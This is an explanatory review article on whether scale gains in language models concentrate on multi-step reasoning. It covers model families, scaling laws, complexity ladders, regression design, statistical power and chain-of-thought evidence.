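# Do larger language models gain most on complex multi-step reasoning? Evidence from comparisons by model size

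## What it means for scale gains to be concentrated in multi-step reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers release these models in a wide range of sizes, and the larger ones usually score higher on tests. A common claim is that large models beat small ones only narrowly on simple questions but by a wide margin on problems that take many steps. Testing this claim requires defining some terms and stating it more precisely than usual.

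### Model sizes and how developers train them

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually written N. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models from 2.3 billion (2.3B) to 31 billion (31B) parameters. Models that one developer releases together in several sizes form a family. Comparing models within a family is the obvious way to vary size while keeping most other factors the same. Some factors still differ, however, such as Gemma 4's pretraining data, which included audio for the 2.3B, 4.5B and 12B models but not for the 31B.

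Parameter count (N) is a poor guide to ability when comparing models from different families. The 2.3B Gemma 4 roughly matches the 27B model of the previous generation. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a study of small agents running on a single graphics card, mentions a 4.7B model that outscored another developer's 35.5B model on the same eighteen tasks. The 35.5B model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its total size determines how much memory it needs, and its active size determines most of the computation per token. It has about three billion active parameters, fewer than the 4.7B model has.

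Neither the active nor the total parameter count is simply the right measure of a mixture-of-experts model's size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trains probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, on a truth-detection task. Two mixture-of-experts models gave probe errors like those of ordinary ("dense") models sized between their active and total counts, somewhat nearer the total. Two models and one task are limited evidence, but they are reason enough to quote both counts.

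Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 7B and a 32B model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then made several models from each base. Instruction tuning, or further training on examples of instructions and good responses, produced Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Reasoning training produced Olmo 3 Think, which first writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps on the way to an answer. For 17 × 6, a chain of thought might be "10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, so 102". Developers teach this by having the model imitate worked examples, by using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, or both. Olmo 3 Think was trained with both methods, while a 7B variant called RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the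 base model.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models ranging from 0.6B parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 235B total and 22B active parameters. The team trained the flagships with reinforcement learning and the smaller models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of larger ones. It found distillation cheaper and more effective for the smaller models. A small finished Qwen3 model therefore differs from a flagship in training method as well as size.

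### The claim, stated exactly

Take a smaller model, a larger model, and a set of tasks that are alike except for the number of dependent steps, k. A step is dependent if it needs the result of an earlier one. Let S(k) be the share of k-step tasks that the smaller model solves and B(k) the share that the bigger model solves. The scale gain is

G(k) = B(k) − S(k),

and the claim is that G(k) rises as k rises. (A statistician would call this a positive interaction between size and complexity.)

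Suppose a smaller model solves 95% of two-step problems and 40% of eight-step problems, while a larger model solves 98% and 75%. The larger model gains 3 points on two-step problems and 35 on eight-step problems, so the claim that scale helps most on complex multi-step reasoning holds for this pair. If the larger model had instead solved 98% and 43%, it would still be better at both lengths, but the claim would be false because the gain would be 3 points at each.

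The larger model's advantage cannot keep growing with problem length, because both models fail on long enough problems. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of one distilled family, from 1.5B to 70B, on adding up lists of 2 to 500 whole numbers, with 100 different lists at each length. At every model size, the success rate fell roughly exponentially with list length n. The decay constant, which is larger when the fall is slower, was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If one ignores the floor in their fitted curve and assumes certain success on an empty list, the chance of a correct sum is about exp(−n/26) for the smallest model and exp(−n/364) for the largest. These formulas give 68% against 97% at ten numbers, a gain of 29 points, and 2% against 76% at a hundred, a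 gain of 74. At five hundred they give roughly zero against 25%, so the gain falls to 25 points. The claim that gains rise with length therefore applies only to some range of lengths, and a study that tests only very short or very long problems can miss the rise altogether.

The claim that scale gains are concentrated in multi-step reasoning is often confused with claims that are easier to show, such as that larger models are better at reasoning. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) tested pairs of models from two families on benchmarks in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. The 32B Qwen3 model averaged 65.8% against 59.4% for the 8B, and the 120B GPT-OSS model averaged 66.9% against 59.5% for the 20B. They then selected the questions on which the larger model succeeded at least six times more often in ten attempts, and had another model compare the two chains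 of thought. The larger models were better at spotting the constraints a solution must satisfy and using them to rule out dead ends. This helps explain how larger models succeed where smaller ones fail, but it doesn't show whether their advantage grows with the number of steps, because Lin and Huang did not vary that number and their close analysis left out the questions where size made little difference.

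Large gaps on hard benchmarks are also easy to find. In Google DeepMind's results for Gemma 4, the 31B model leads the 2.3B by 4 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions (98.9 against 94.6). The lead is 25 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam (85.2 against 60.0), and 52 points on the 2026 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition (89.2 against 37.5). This pattern may mean that scale helps most with multi-step reasoning, but the benchmarks differ in more than the number of steps. Competition problems take more steps than formatting instructions, but each step is also harder, and some problems require theorems that few texts mention. The small model also scored above 94 on IFEval, which left little room for a gain.

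Emergence is the idea that some abilities appear only above a certain model size. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes it as the pattern in which models below some parameter count score near chance or show no trend. Emergence concerns how the score on one task changes with model size, while the claim about multi-step reasoning compares gains across tasks with different numbers of steps. Either can hold without the other. A one-step skill could appear abruptly, and tasks with more steps could gain more even if every task improved smoothly with size.

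### Four things called complexity

"Complex" is the loosest word in the claim. A small word problem shows how many things it can mean:

*A baker makes 4 trays of a dozen rolls each and sells 30. How many rolls are left?*

This takes two arithmetic steps, 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 30 = 18. Any of these changes would make the problem more complex.

- More steps: the baker sells 30, gives half of the rest to a school, and packs what remains in bags of 3. How many bags are there? The working now runs 48, 18, 9, 3, and each number depends on the one before.
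- Harder steps: the baker makes 47 trays of 286 rolls and sells 9,758. There are still two steps, 13,442 and then 3,684, but few people could do either in their head.
- Longer input: the original sentences stay as they are, scattered through three pages about the bakery's opening hours, flour suppliers and regular customers. The arithmetic does not change at all.
- Rarer knowledge: each tray holds a long hundred of rolls. The solver has to know that a long hundred is an old unit meaning 120, just as the original requires knowing that a dozen is 12. After that come the same two steps, 480 and 450.

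The claim concerns only the added steps. A larger model could do better on any of the other three versions for reasons unrelated to chaining steps together. This is most obvious on the long hundred, where it may have retained a fact that the small model did not. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They reserve "reasoning" for tasks that require a nontrivial transformation of information, such as a multi-step deduction, and warn against counting every general improvement as an improvement in reasoning.

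The distinction between a harder problem and a longer one is not always clear, because what counts as a step depends partly on who is solving the problem and how. Computing 47 × 286 is one hard step for a model that must answer at once, but a model that writes a chain of thought can break it into several easy steps.

Real tests also tend to change several things at once. In the addition task that Laber and colleagues used, a longer list means more additions and more text to read. They also ran a task that helps separate the two, in which the model gets a list of numbers and a position and only has to return the number at that position. Lengthening that list mainly adds reading. *LongReasonArena* (2025), a benchmark run on 14 models, measures the effects of step count and input length separately. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the expected number of steps, but it barely changed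 with input length until the input passed roughly a hundred tokens, and then it dropped sharply. A study that reports only that "longer problems" are harder for small models does not separate these two effects.

### What scaling laws do and do not predict

Scaling laws are the best-known quantitative results about model size, and it is natural to look to them for an answer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a penalty that is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With ample training data, the loss followed

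loss = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95; sixteen times the parameters brings it to about 0.81 of where it began. The form most researchers now use adds a term for data:

loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

Here D is the number of training tokens, E is a floor that remains at any scale, and the other letters are constants fitted to the measurements.

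The loss is an average over tokens, and very few tokens in ordinary text are steps in a derivation. A 5% fall could come from better prediction of names and dates, of grammar, or of a few key steps in an argument, and the average would not show which. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) note in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that researchers typically measure scaling laws on aggregate test sets, which also averages over kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and cautioned that its smooth decline "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

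Performance on individual tasks changes much less predictably with scale than the loss does. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The rest had noisy results, stayed flat, changed abruptly, or got worse over part of the range. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes some tasks improving steadily with scale, others levelling off, and a few deteriorating.

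*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when their sizes differ. This pattern helps predict when two models will perform alike, but not which abilities a further drop in loss will improve.

### Three views, and what depends on them

Researchers have filled that gap in three ways. The first view is that scale helps multi-step reasoning most, because larger networks are disproportionately better at carrying a chain of dependent steps through to the end. The second is that scale helps stored knowledge most, because extra parameters mainly give a model room for more facts. The third is that scale makes each step slightly more reliable, and these small improvements compound into a large one over long tasks. G(k) would also rise over some range under the third view,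 so a rising gain would not by itself show that larger models have a special ability to solve long problems.

Where the gains are concentrated matters to anyone deciding whether a small model will do. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, offers its V4 series in two sizes. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. DeepSeek reports that Flash is weaker on knowledge tests but comparable on reasoning when it gets a larger budget of thinking tokens. Flash still trails on the harder agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a job. If a small model is limited by missing facts, a search tool may be an inexpensive fix. If it struggles with long chains of steps, search will help little, and the user must pay for the larger model or split the job into shorter pieces and check each one.

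It also matters to researchers, who routinely test ideas on small models because large ones are so expensive to train. When Ettinger and colleagues did this while developing Olmo 3, their small models scored no better than chance on some tasks, and noise hid the differences between designs. They pooled related tasks and used substitute measures that still registered progress at small sizes. Lourie and colleagues are more hopeful about small-scale experiments. They recovered an accurate scaling law from models of 4 to 34 million parameters when they tried 256 training configurations at each size, but could not estimate it reliably with 16. That law predicts loss, however, and applies to abilities only through the equal-loss regularity. If scale mostly improves single steps, measuring those steps carefully in a small model could help a great deal in forecasting how a large one handles long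 problems. Forecasting would be harder if larger models are better at the chaining itself, because a small model that fails at step three gives researchers very little to extrapolate from.

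## How size-stratified comparisons are designed

To measure how the scale gain changes with the number of steps, a researcher would ideally use models that differ only in size and problems that differ only in length, but neither is easy to arrange. A size-stratified evaluation groups models by size and gives every group the same tasks. Researchers choose the models in four main ways: by size band, from a single family, from a research suite, or from the tiers that companies sell.

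### Choosing the models

The loosest design pools models from many developers into size bands, such as under 10B, 10B to 40B, and above 40B. This provides plenty of models, but the developer, release date, training text and post-training also vary between bands. Even models of the same size can score very differently. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with other models, including two instruction-tuned 70B models, K2-V2 and Apertus. On MATH, a set of competition problems that need long solutions, K2-V2 scored 94.5 and Apertus 36.2, a gap of 58 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that relies more on knowledge, they scored 88.4 and 70.2, a gap of 18 points. If the larger models in a pooled sample also had better training, the results will look as if larger size had improved multi-step reasoning most.

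Comparing sizes within one family removes the differences between developers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3 models of 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B and Gemma 3 models of 4B, 12B and 27B. As with Gemma 4, though, training can still vary with size. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) pretrained their 7B, 13B and 32B models on 3.9, 5 and 6.06 trillion tokens. They also used a different peak learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) at each size, and a different form of attention in the 32B model. In Olmo 3, the 7B was trained on more text than the 32B, with 5.93 trillion tokens against 5.5 trillion. The 7B figure is the count in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The 32B then got twice as much text in the stage that teaches a model to handle long inputs, and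 its latest reasoning version had a longer run of reinforcement learning.

Model families also offer few sizes. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they could get at most four sizes from any one family. Developers do not always release the base model, the version before post-training. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3 32B has no released base model, so outsiders cannot check how much of its advantage was already present before post-training.

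A research suite is a family of models that researchers train in order to compare them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set the pattern with *Pythia*, which has eight sizes from 70M to 12B parameters. They trained every model on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, and saved 154 snapshots of each. Some settings still changed with size. For example, the peak learning rate was about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves the 1B model out of its comparisons, partly because it has fewer layers than the next smaller model and was trained with a different number format. The smaller models were also trained more thoroughly for their size, since 300 billion tokens is about 4,300 per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B.

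Later suites set the number of training tokens differently. *DataDecide* (2025) trains models of 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, on each of 25 text collections, and larger models are generally trained on more tokens. It trains each combination three times, changing only the random starting point, which shows how much models vary when size and data are the same. Users need to check which snapshots are available, since *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reports that the last ones released for the 750M size stop at about 41% of the planned tokens.

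Delphi, a 2026 suite from the open Marin project, fixes the amount of computation instead. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) counts 88 training runs, 81 of them spread over seven compute budgets. Training takes roughly 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) arithmetic operations, so within a budget, doubling the number of parameters halves the number of training tokens. One of these models, described on Marin Community's page *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Comparing models within a budget is a good way to find the best size for that amount of computation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size well because larger models are trained on less data.

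Two other suites help control for specific confounds. Open-sci-ref (OpenEuroLLM, 2025) has four model sizes, from 0.13B to 1.7B parameters, and training lengths of 50 billion, 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens, so researchers can vary size and the amount of training data separately. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues) includes models of up to 2B parameters in many shapes, which helps to separate the effect of parameter count from that of the number of layers.

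The main weakness of research suites is that their models are small and untuned. The largest Delphi model has 25B parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, a tenth as many as Olmo 3. Marin Community also warns that below about 10²¹ training operations, accuracy on its benchmarks stays near chance even while the probability of the right answer improves. Scoring long problems only as right or wrong would therefore not show how two such models differ.

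Commercial tiers, by contrast, include some of the most capable models available, but their developers keep the sizes secret. Epoch AI, a research group, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol in a study of response delays and noted that price need not reflect the cost of running a model. Price is therefore a doubtful stand-in for size. Researchers can at best rank the tiers by size, and a performance gap between them may come from size, training or the amount of reasoning each model does before answering.

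The table gives examples of these designs. Pooled size bands have no row of their own because they mix models from several.

| Design | Example | Sizes | Pretraining tokens | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family | OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 3.9T, 5T, 6.06T | Same general recipe at each size |
| One family | Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.93T, 5.5T | Instruct and Think at both sizes; longer reinforcement learning for the 32B Think; RL-Zero for the 7B only |
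| One family | Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B | For the 32B, about six times Olmo 3's | Reinforcement learning for the flagships, distillation for smaller models |
| Research suite | Pythia | 70M to 12B | About 300B at every size | None |
| Research suite | DataDecide | 4M to 1B | Up to 100B, depending on size | None |
| Research suite | Delphi | Up to 25B | Up to 600B, depending on compute budget | None |
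| Commercial tiers | GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Building a complexity ladder

The problems must be controlled as carefully as the models. A complexity ladder is a set of problems in which each level adds dependent steps and changes nothing else.

A test problem can use forty numbered boxes, each holding a slip with the number of another box. The prompt lists all forty slips, and the model must name the box reached by starting at box 12 and following the slips k times. Setting k to 2, 4, 8 and 16 gives four levels of difficulty. Every step is a single lookup that depends on the one before. The text supplies all the facts, so having more stored knowledge gives a model no advantage. Only the value of k changes between levels, so the input stays the same length. Setting k to 1 tests a single lookup on its own, and the researcher should try this from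 all forty boxes, since a model may read some parts of the list less reliably than others. The slips should form one loop through all forty boxes, because a model could use a shorter cycle to skip most of the lookups.

Sinha and colleagues built a similar ladder. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the prompt named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the named word, so only the number of turns varied. Models were much more accurate when tested on looking up or adding alone than on both together. On the first turn, all the models except the two 4B ones were nearly perfect.

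Input length is harder to control in a task like this, because every turn makes the conversation longer. To separate the effect of length from that of a model's own earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They attributed any remaining drop from the first turn to length.

Ordinary word problems are harder to grade by number of steps, partly because that number depends on the method. *LongReasonArena* approximates it by the number of lines of code that a reference solution executes. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct record, worked solutions that mark each calculation. It turns 100 grade-school arithmetic problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, in 15 languages. The team could check whether a model had picked out the right numbers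 and reached the right intermediate results, as well as the right answer. Models scored about 3 points lower on newly generated versions than on the original questions, perhaps because the originals were in some models' training data. That possibility is a good reason to generate new problems at every level of difficulty.

### The regression

With several models and several rungs, a researcher can fit one equation to all the results:

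logit P(correct) = family effect + β log N + γc + δ(log N × c) + item effect

Here P(correct) is the chance that a model answers a question correctly. The logit converts it to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The family effect is a number that raises or lowers all models in a family together. N is the number of parameters, counted for convenience in multiples of the smallest model. Logarithms are to base 2, so log N is 0 for the smallest model and rises by 1 with each doubling. The complexity, c, is the number of dependent steps beyond those in the shortest problems. The item effect covers whatever makes one question harder than another of the same length.

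β is then the gain in log-odds from each doubling of size on the shortest problems. γ, which is normally negative, is the change in log-odds that each added step brings for the smallest model. δ is the amount by which that change shifts with each doubling. It carries the claim: if scale helps most on multi-step reasoning, δ is positive.

Suppose the family and item effects add up to 3, with β = 0.3, γ = −0.5 and δ = 0.05. The smallest model then solves 95% of the shortest problems and 50% of those with six more steps. A model eight times larger (log N = 3) solves 98% and 86%. If δ were zero, it would solve 98% and 71%. Its gain in percentage points would still be much bigger on the long problems, even though its gain in log-odds would be the same on both, so whether larger models gain more on long problems can depend on the scoring scale.

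Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind with features of languages in place of step counts. One standard deviation more web text in a language (on a logarithmic scale) raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.77. Each standard deviation increase in log model size reduced that advantage by 0.27, so model size helped most in the languages with the least text. The −0.27 corresponds to δ.

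The family effect controls for differences between families better when estimating β than when estimating δ, because it shifts a family's log-odds by the same amount at every length. Suppose the developer of most of the large models in the sample also trains heavily on long chains of thought, so that its models lose less with each added step. The fitted δ will then partly reflect this difference in training. Letting γ vary by family removes this problem, but δ then depends entirely on comparisons within families, which often have only two or three sizes.

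Held and colleagues developed a similar test. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, at fixed compute budgets. For each pair of task groups, they divided the error on one by the error on the other and fitted the ratio as a power of training compute. The sign of the exponent shows whether the gap is closing or widening. They compared academic subjects, regional varieties of English and risky AI behaviours, but the same method would work with long problems in one group and short ones in the other. It would measure the effect of compute, which depends on both model size and the amount of training data.

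### How many questions, and how many models

Call one model at one problem length a cell, and suppose each cell has 200 independent questions. If the model gets about half of them right, the standard error of its score (roughly, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

A scale gain is the difference between two cells, whose variances add, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single cell, or 5 points. The difference between the gains on long and short problems involves four cells and has a standard error of 7 points. At the usual 5% significance level, an observed difference of less than about 14 points could be due to chance.

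To have an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a true difference of 10 points, a researcher needs a standard error of about 10 / 2.8 = 3.6 points. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance test, and 0.84, for 80% power. The number of questions per cell is then

n = 2.8² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 780,

or more than 3,100 answers in all. Many published comparisons by size have far fewer.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the two models' scores question by question to cancel the shared difficulty. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 5 points to 3.5 for a scale gain, and from 7 to 5 for the difference between two gains. About 390 questions per cell are then enough.

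Related questions increase the standard error. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. Ladders generated from templates have the same problem. Enevoldsen and colleagues asked 20 versions of each of their 100 templates in every language. If those 2,000 questions were independent, the standard error of a model's score could not exceed 1.1 points. Their estimate was 2.3, and they calculated that halving it would take 400 templates. Underestimating the standard error seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

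Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, which adds further noise because the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging over several answers to each question reduces it. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten shrinks the smallest scale gain that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. For a difference between two scale gains, the figures would be about 19 and 11. Ten answers to the same question still count as one question. Miller also advises against lowering the randomness setting to get steadier answers, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make the estimate noisier overall.

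Adding more questions and answers to a test measures the tested models more precisely, but it does not show whether those models are typical of their sizes. A researcher who tests one 7B model and one 70B model has only one comparison of sizes, however many questions the test has. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' study, for example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where their equation predicted 75%. If it had been the large model in a two-model study, extra questions would only have measured its unusually low score more precisely.

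A straight line always fits the results of two models perfectly, which leaves no scatter for estimating uncertainty, and four sizes leave only a little. Enevoldsen and colleagues accounted for variation between models by giving each model its own random effect and adding another for each combination of model and language. A study of step counts would need an equivalent term that lets each model lose more or less accuracy per added step than its size predicts. Without it, the standard error of δ reflects mainly the number of questions and will usually be too small.

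### Settings that can imitate an effect of size

Evaluators normally cap the number of tokens a model may write. Longer problems need longer working, so a cap that never matters on short problems can cut off many answers on long ones. If small models are also more prone to rambling or repetitive output, the cap lowers their scores most on the highest rungs, and δ comes out positive for reasons largely unrelated to reasoning ability. Enevoldsen and colleagues dropped two small models for such problems. EuroLLM-1.7B ran past its own limit of 4,096 tokens in 54% of cases, and Qwen3.5 0.8B, in reasoning mode, returned almost nothing in 95%. Leaving such models out avoids scoring a technical failure as a wrong answer, but it narrows the range of sizes. Reporting the share of unfinished answers in every cell and rerunning the worst cells with a higher limit is safer.

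Answer extraction can cause a similar bias. A program usually looks for the final answer in a set format, and a model that solves the problem but doesn't use the format gets no credit. In the multilingual test, the share of answers in the required format ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi. Enevoldsen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their program could not read it, because they considered following the instruction part of the task. That is defensible, but a study of reasoning should also report accuracy among the readable answers. Sinha and colleagues gave worked examples of the format to their models and then checked that formatting mistakes were not the main cause of failure.

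Researchers also have to choose which parameters to count in N. In small models, a large share of the parameters can be in the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving embeddings out of the count. The largest Pythia model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total parameters, and about 600 times without embeddings.

The choice matters more for mixture-of-experts models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion active parameters and a trillion in total, so switching between the two counts moves the model almost five doublings along the log N axis. Active size alone is not an adequate measure, since *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) finds that adding total parameters generally improves performance when active parameters stay fixed. Enevoldsen and colleagues avoided the question by testing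 only dense models, but that excludes many of the largest open models. A study that includes mixture-of-experts models can fit the regression once with each count. If the sign of δ changes, the result depends on how size is defined, which remains unsettled.

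## The case that larger models gain most on multi-step reasoning

People who hold this view argue that smaller models fall further behind larger ones as problems require more steps. Long problems call for skills that one-step questions barely test, such as working out what any solution must satisfy and dropping an approach that cannot succeed. A small model may match a larger one on facts and arithmetic, they argue, but it lacks the capacity to learn these other skills.

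### Written steps and the 100-billion threshold

Much of the case goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which gave models a few examples before each question. In one condition the examples contained only questions and answers, and in the other they also showed the intermediate steps, which led the models to write out steps of their own. The models included GPT-3 (350M to 175B parameters, as far as outsiders could tell), LaMDA (422M to 137B) and PaLM (8B to 540B). Writing out steps helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly.

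The benefit also depended on how many steps a problem took. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps, writing out the steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. On SingleOp, where each problem takes one step, it raised scores only slightly or lowered them.

These results measure the benefit of writing steps, which affects the scale gain. When both models write steps, the scale gain equals the gap between their direct-answer scores plus any extra benefit the larger model gets from the steps. In 2022 that extra benefit was small on one-step problems and large on GSM8K, so written steps made the scale gain rise with complexity. This contrast somewhat overstates the support for the claim, because GSM8K had the lowest direct-answer scores of the benchmarks and so the most room for improvement.

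Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning steps themselves improved the answers. In one test, models printed a row of dots as long as the required equation, which gave them extra computation but no reasoning. In another, models wrote the reasoning after the answer, which might still call up useful knowledge. Neither did better than answering directly. This is good evidence that the large models were using the sequence of steps, and it is hard to explain if larger models mainly know more facts. When the team compared PaLM 62B with PaLM 540B, the larger model avoided many of the smaller one's errors, both missing steps and misread questions, though only the missing steps are clearly failures of multi-step reasoning.

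*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, another 2022 paper led by Jason Wei, included this pattern in a broader argument that some abilities emerge as models get larger. Lin and Huang list multi-step reasoning among these abilities in their summary of that line of work. Critics replied that some of the apparent jumps came from how tasks were scored.

Models far below the 100-billion-parameter threshold now use chains of thought well. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tests Qwen-2.5 models of 7B and 32B and an 8B Llama model. On GSM8K, the 7B model scored 23.1% and the 32B model 39.9% when answering directly. With written steps, all three models scored between 70% and 94%, so the 7B model gained at least 47 points and the 32B model at most about 54. On MATH, the accuracy of direct answers fell steadily as problems needed more serial computation, while accuracy with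 written steps stayed roughly level. So a small model that writes out its steps can solve many problems that once seemed to require a large one, at least at this level of difficulty.

The older pattern, in which larger models gain more from reasoning, partly holds in text classification. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), long chains of thought raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 80.44 to 80.70, but were among the best strategies for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Tree of thoughts, a more elaborate method in which the model explores several branches, cut Gemma-3-4B's score from 63.05 to 43.34. Extra reasoning seems more likely to hurt small models. But classifying a text takes few dependent steps, so these results provide little evidence about long problems.

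### What larger models do differently

If larger models are better at reasoning itself, the reasoning steps they write out should differ from those of smaller models. Lin and Huang tried to find out how, using the Qwen3 pair and the GPT-OSS pair, whose average gains were 6.43 and 7.38 points respectively. The reported margins on the averages are about ±5 points for Qwen3 and ±2 for GPT-OSS, so the Qwen3 gain is less certain.

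Lin and Huang kept only the questions that the larger model solved much more reliably, which left 115 for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. They used Gemini 3 Pro to compare pairs of solutions, one from each model, and list the strengths that explained the larger model's success. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,824 descriptions of strengths for Qwen3 and 1,963 for GPT-OSS. A clustering program sorted each set into six groups, and they used GPT-5.2 to name the groups and help choose among possible groupings.

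The most common theme was the larger models' use of constraints, which Lin and Huang call constraint-guided reasoning. Besides ruling out dead ends, the larger models restate the problem in terms of its constraints and check intermediate results against them. The smaller models more often try cases one after another. The constraints might be conserved quantities in chemistry or, in number theory, remainders that repeat in a cycle.

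They also classified the smaller models' first mistakes into five stages, from reading the question to writing down the answer. The mistakes clustered at two stages, turning the problem into a workable form and carrying out the procedure. Finding the right reformulation may reduce the number of steps needed, so the larger model's advantage could come from making one difficult choice well rather than from sustaining a longer chain of steps. The clearest evidence of better chaining comes from programming, where Qwen3-32B was better at updating variables after every operation. Other programming groups involved producing output in exactly the right format.

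The design limits what these descriptions can prove, because Lin and Huang chose questions on which the larger model won and told Gemini which solution was correct before asking it to explain why. A judge that knows which solution is correct can usually find something to praise in it. A fairer test would add questions on which the smaller model won and hide the result from the judge. If "uses constraints" appeared just as often among the smaller model's wins, it would describe correct solutions in general. With no easy tasks for comparison, a gain of 6 or 7 points also can't show that scale helps most on hard ones.

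### Why a small model might never learn the harder tasks

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that this difference in behaviour comes from competition between tasks during training. They start from the scaling law that has separate terms for model size and training data. With unlimited data, the data term vanishes but the size term remains, so a small model trained forever can still end with a higher loss than a larger model trained on a finite amount of text. The small model must be unable to learn some part of the data, though we can't tell from the formula which part.

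To find out, they trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. Each task depends on a set of independent features, and a network of width N can represent N features in total. They define a feature's utility as

utility = (how often its task appears) × (how much of the task it explains),

and prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each task has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's features have strengths of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's strongest feature has a strength of 0.05. A network of width four learns only features of the common task, even though the fourth adds little. A network needs a width of at least five to learn anything about the rare task. In this setting, a complex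 task is one whose signal is spread over many features, so a network needs more width to learn it well.

The theorem describes where training should end. The path there depends on what happens between one rare example and the next:

- A rare example shifts the network's weights slightly towards a solution for its task.
- In a small network the common tasks still have errors left to correct, and their updates push the same weights back.
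- By the time the next rare example arrives, little of the first shift remains, and learning starts again from almost nothing.
- In a large network the common tasks are nearly solved. Their updates are weak because little error is left, so the first shift survives and the next one adds to it.

Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplying the missed examples all at once, so that total exposure stayed the same. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but they hurt narrow ones far more. Tasks that a network had no room for were still unlearned after a million steps, ten times the usual run. Any of these networks could have learned any one of the tasks alone, so the small network fails because of the other tasks it has to learn.

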